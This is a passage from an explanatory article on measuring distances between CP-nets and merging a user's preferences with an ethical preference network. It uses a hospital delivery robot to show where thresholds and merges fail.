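The upper sum covers every row on which the networks differ, and the lower sum covers every variable. The number of variables is m. For each variable, f is the number of variables after it in the order, and k is the number of its parents. With the order Q, N, T, the network of the user who prefers silent entries differs in one row of N, where f and k are both 1. The formula gives 4/28, or about 0.14, compared with the exact value of 0.20.

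The second approximation, I-CPD, needs no shared order. It counts the pairs that each differing row reverses and gives more weight to variables with more children.

Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations on 1,000 random networks of each size from two to nine variables. At nine variables, computing the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair of networks, while the approximations took 27 milliseconds. Comparisons of which of two networks was closer to a third were wrong about 9 per cent of the time with O-CPD and about 13 per cent with I-CPD. For networks with no shared order, I-CPD's average error settled at around 7 per cent. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, so individual errors can be larger.

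In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the distance instead. CPMetric encodes the arrows and tables of each CP-net as a list of numbers, then uses the two lists to predict the distance. The researchers trained it on pairs of random CP-nets with three to seven variables, for which they had computed the exact distance.

At seven variables, the best version had an average error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.037 for I-CPD. It was also faster, taking about 0.14 milliseconds per comparison, while I-CPD took 4.65. In a second task, it placed each distance in one of ten equal intervals. Its best F-scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for perfect answers, ranged from 0.69 to 0.75 depending on the number of variables. Random guessing would score about 0.19. At seven variables, however, it was off by a third of an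 interval on average, hardly better than I-CPD.

Most pairs of random CP-nets are a moderate distance apart, so CPMetric was trained on few pairs that nearly agree. Those pairs matter most for deciding whether a user's preferences are close enough to the ethical ones.

Designers who use lexicographic preference trees have an easier task. Li and Kazimipour (2018), in *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, traverse two trees to count the pairs on which the trees disagree, even if the trees rank the variables' importance differently.

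### Thresholds and compromises

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, explain how an agent would use the distance:

1. If the distance between the two networks is below a threshold, the agent acts on the user's preferences.
2. Otherwise, it goes down the user's ordering until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between decisions, determines what is acceptable.

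In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, Loreggia (2018) reports experiments in which following the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions, as measured by the user's preferences. This suggests that users may give up little when decisions follow the principles, but the experiments did not test whether the compromises were ethically good.

Whether compromises are good depends on how the designers measure the distance between decisions. Suppose a user wants the robot to take the short cut through the room but otherwise agrees with the ethical network. The distance between the two networks is 12/26, or 0.46, which exceeds the first threshold of 0.25, so the robot must look for a compromise. The designers count the variables on which a decision differs from the ethically best one, qn't (stay out, silent, on time), and allow one difference.

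The user's favourite is q'nt (enter, notify, on time), which differs in two variables, so the robot rejects it. The first acceptable decision in the user's ordering is q'n't (enter, silent, on time), which differs only in Q. The robot therefore enters without telling anyone, although the ethical network ranks this below the notified entry that the robot rejected. Counting variables ignores that the right notification depends on whether the robot enters. Penalties that respect the ethical network would avoid this mistake. With the earlier penalties of 4 for entry, 2 for lateness and 1 for a wrong notification, any limit below 4 would keep the robot out of the room.

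### What a small distance can hide

The first threshold has a more basic weakness, because the distance counts disagreements without regard to how serious they are. Four users who each differ from the robot's ethical network in one respect illustrate this:

| The user would rather the robot | Exact distance | O-CPD, order Q, N, T |
|---|---|---|
| Notified the staff needlessly when it stays out | 0.20 | 0.14 |
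| Stayed silent when it enters | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Delivered late | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Entered the room | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The first user's preferences would cause a small nuisance, while the second user's would let a robot enter a restricted room without warning anyone inside, yet their distances are identical. With a threshold of 0.25 on the exact distance, the robot would act on the second user's preferences but not on those of the third, who only wants late deliveries. In a larger network, a single dangerous row can contribute even less to the total distance.

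Designers could respond by putting the gravest matter first, because O-CPD gives more weight to variables that come earlier in the order. If the networks differ on the first variable, the distance is at least one half. This works for entering the room but not for notification, which has to come after its parent. Ordering the variables also can't give different weights to two rows of the same table. Designers could weight each row by severity, but they would then need the kind of numbers that CP-nets were meant to avoid.

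A better reply is to check decisions as well as networks. On an ordinary night, the second user's favourite outcome is the ethical one, so the disagreement has no effect. It matters only when the robot has to enter the room, and a check at that moment would detect it. In Rossi and Mattei's procedure, the robot checks decisions only after the networks have failed the first test. The designers could make it check every decision and treat the most serious norms as hard constraints that no threshold can relax.

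Measuring the distance only over feasible outcomes would also help, since many disagreements concern outcomes the robot can never bring about. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) defines a similarity measure for networks with constraints.

### Merging the networks

The designers could avoid thresholds by combining the two networks into one. When several people have equal standing, the usual method is a vote. For yes-or-no variables, the hospital could run a forward sweep that adopts the majority's preferred value at each step. Loreggia and colleagues prove that this sweep picks the same outcome as the closest set of networks in which everyone agrees, as measured by O-CPD. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) contrasts such compromises with a middle ground, which preserves some agreement among all stakeholders but may not be enough to decide what to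 do.

Voting works poorly for combining one user's network with one ethical network, because the two votes cancel out whenever they disagree. It would also give the user's wishes the same weight as the ethical priorities. Henckens and colleagues avoid both problems with asymmetric merging, which uses one network only to fill gaps in the other. They compare this to legal systems in which a higher authority's norms override a lower one's.

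The procedure expands every row into one row for each situation it covers and adds any variables that the first network lacks. It then copies rows from the second network wherever the first has none, and compresses the result. Henckens and colleagues estimate that the running time grows with the fifth power of the number of variables. But under their definition of the first step, one unconditional row in a network of twenty yes-or-no variables becomes 524,288 rows, so the method suits only small networks as it stands.

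Suppose the ethical network covers the room and notification, and the second user's network adds a preference for punctual deliveries. The merged network takes the preference for punctuality from the user's network and keeps the ethical network's row about notifying the staff after an entry. The merge removes the dangerous preference, even if it would have added little to the distance between the two networks.

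Values that appear only in the user's network need more care. Suppose the ethical network ranks three ways to handle an entry, from best to worst: call the nurse, send a message, stay silent. The user ranks five: sound a siren, stay silent, flash a light, call the nurse, send a message. The procedure keeps the ethical order and tries to add the siren and the light. It leaves out the light, because nothing can rank below silence and above calling the nurse when calling the nurse already ranks above silence. It puts the siren at the top, because the user prefers it to everything else. The merged order keeps every ethical preference, but the robot's first choice is now to sound a siren at night.

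Keeping the ethical rows intact does not make them more important. The merged network has the same tables as the designers' original, so the ethical norm about the room does not outweigh the user's wish for punctuality until somebody adds a statement of importance.
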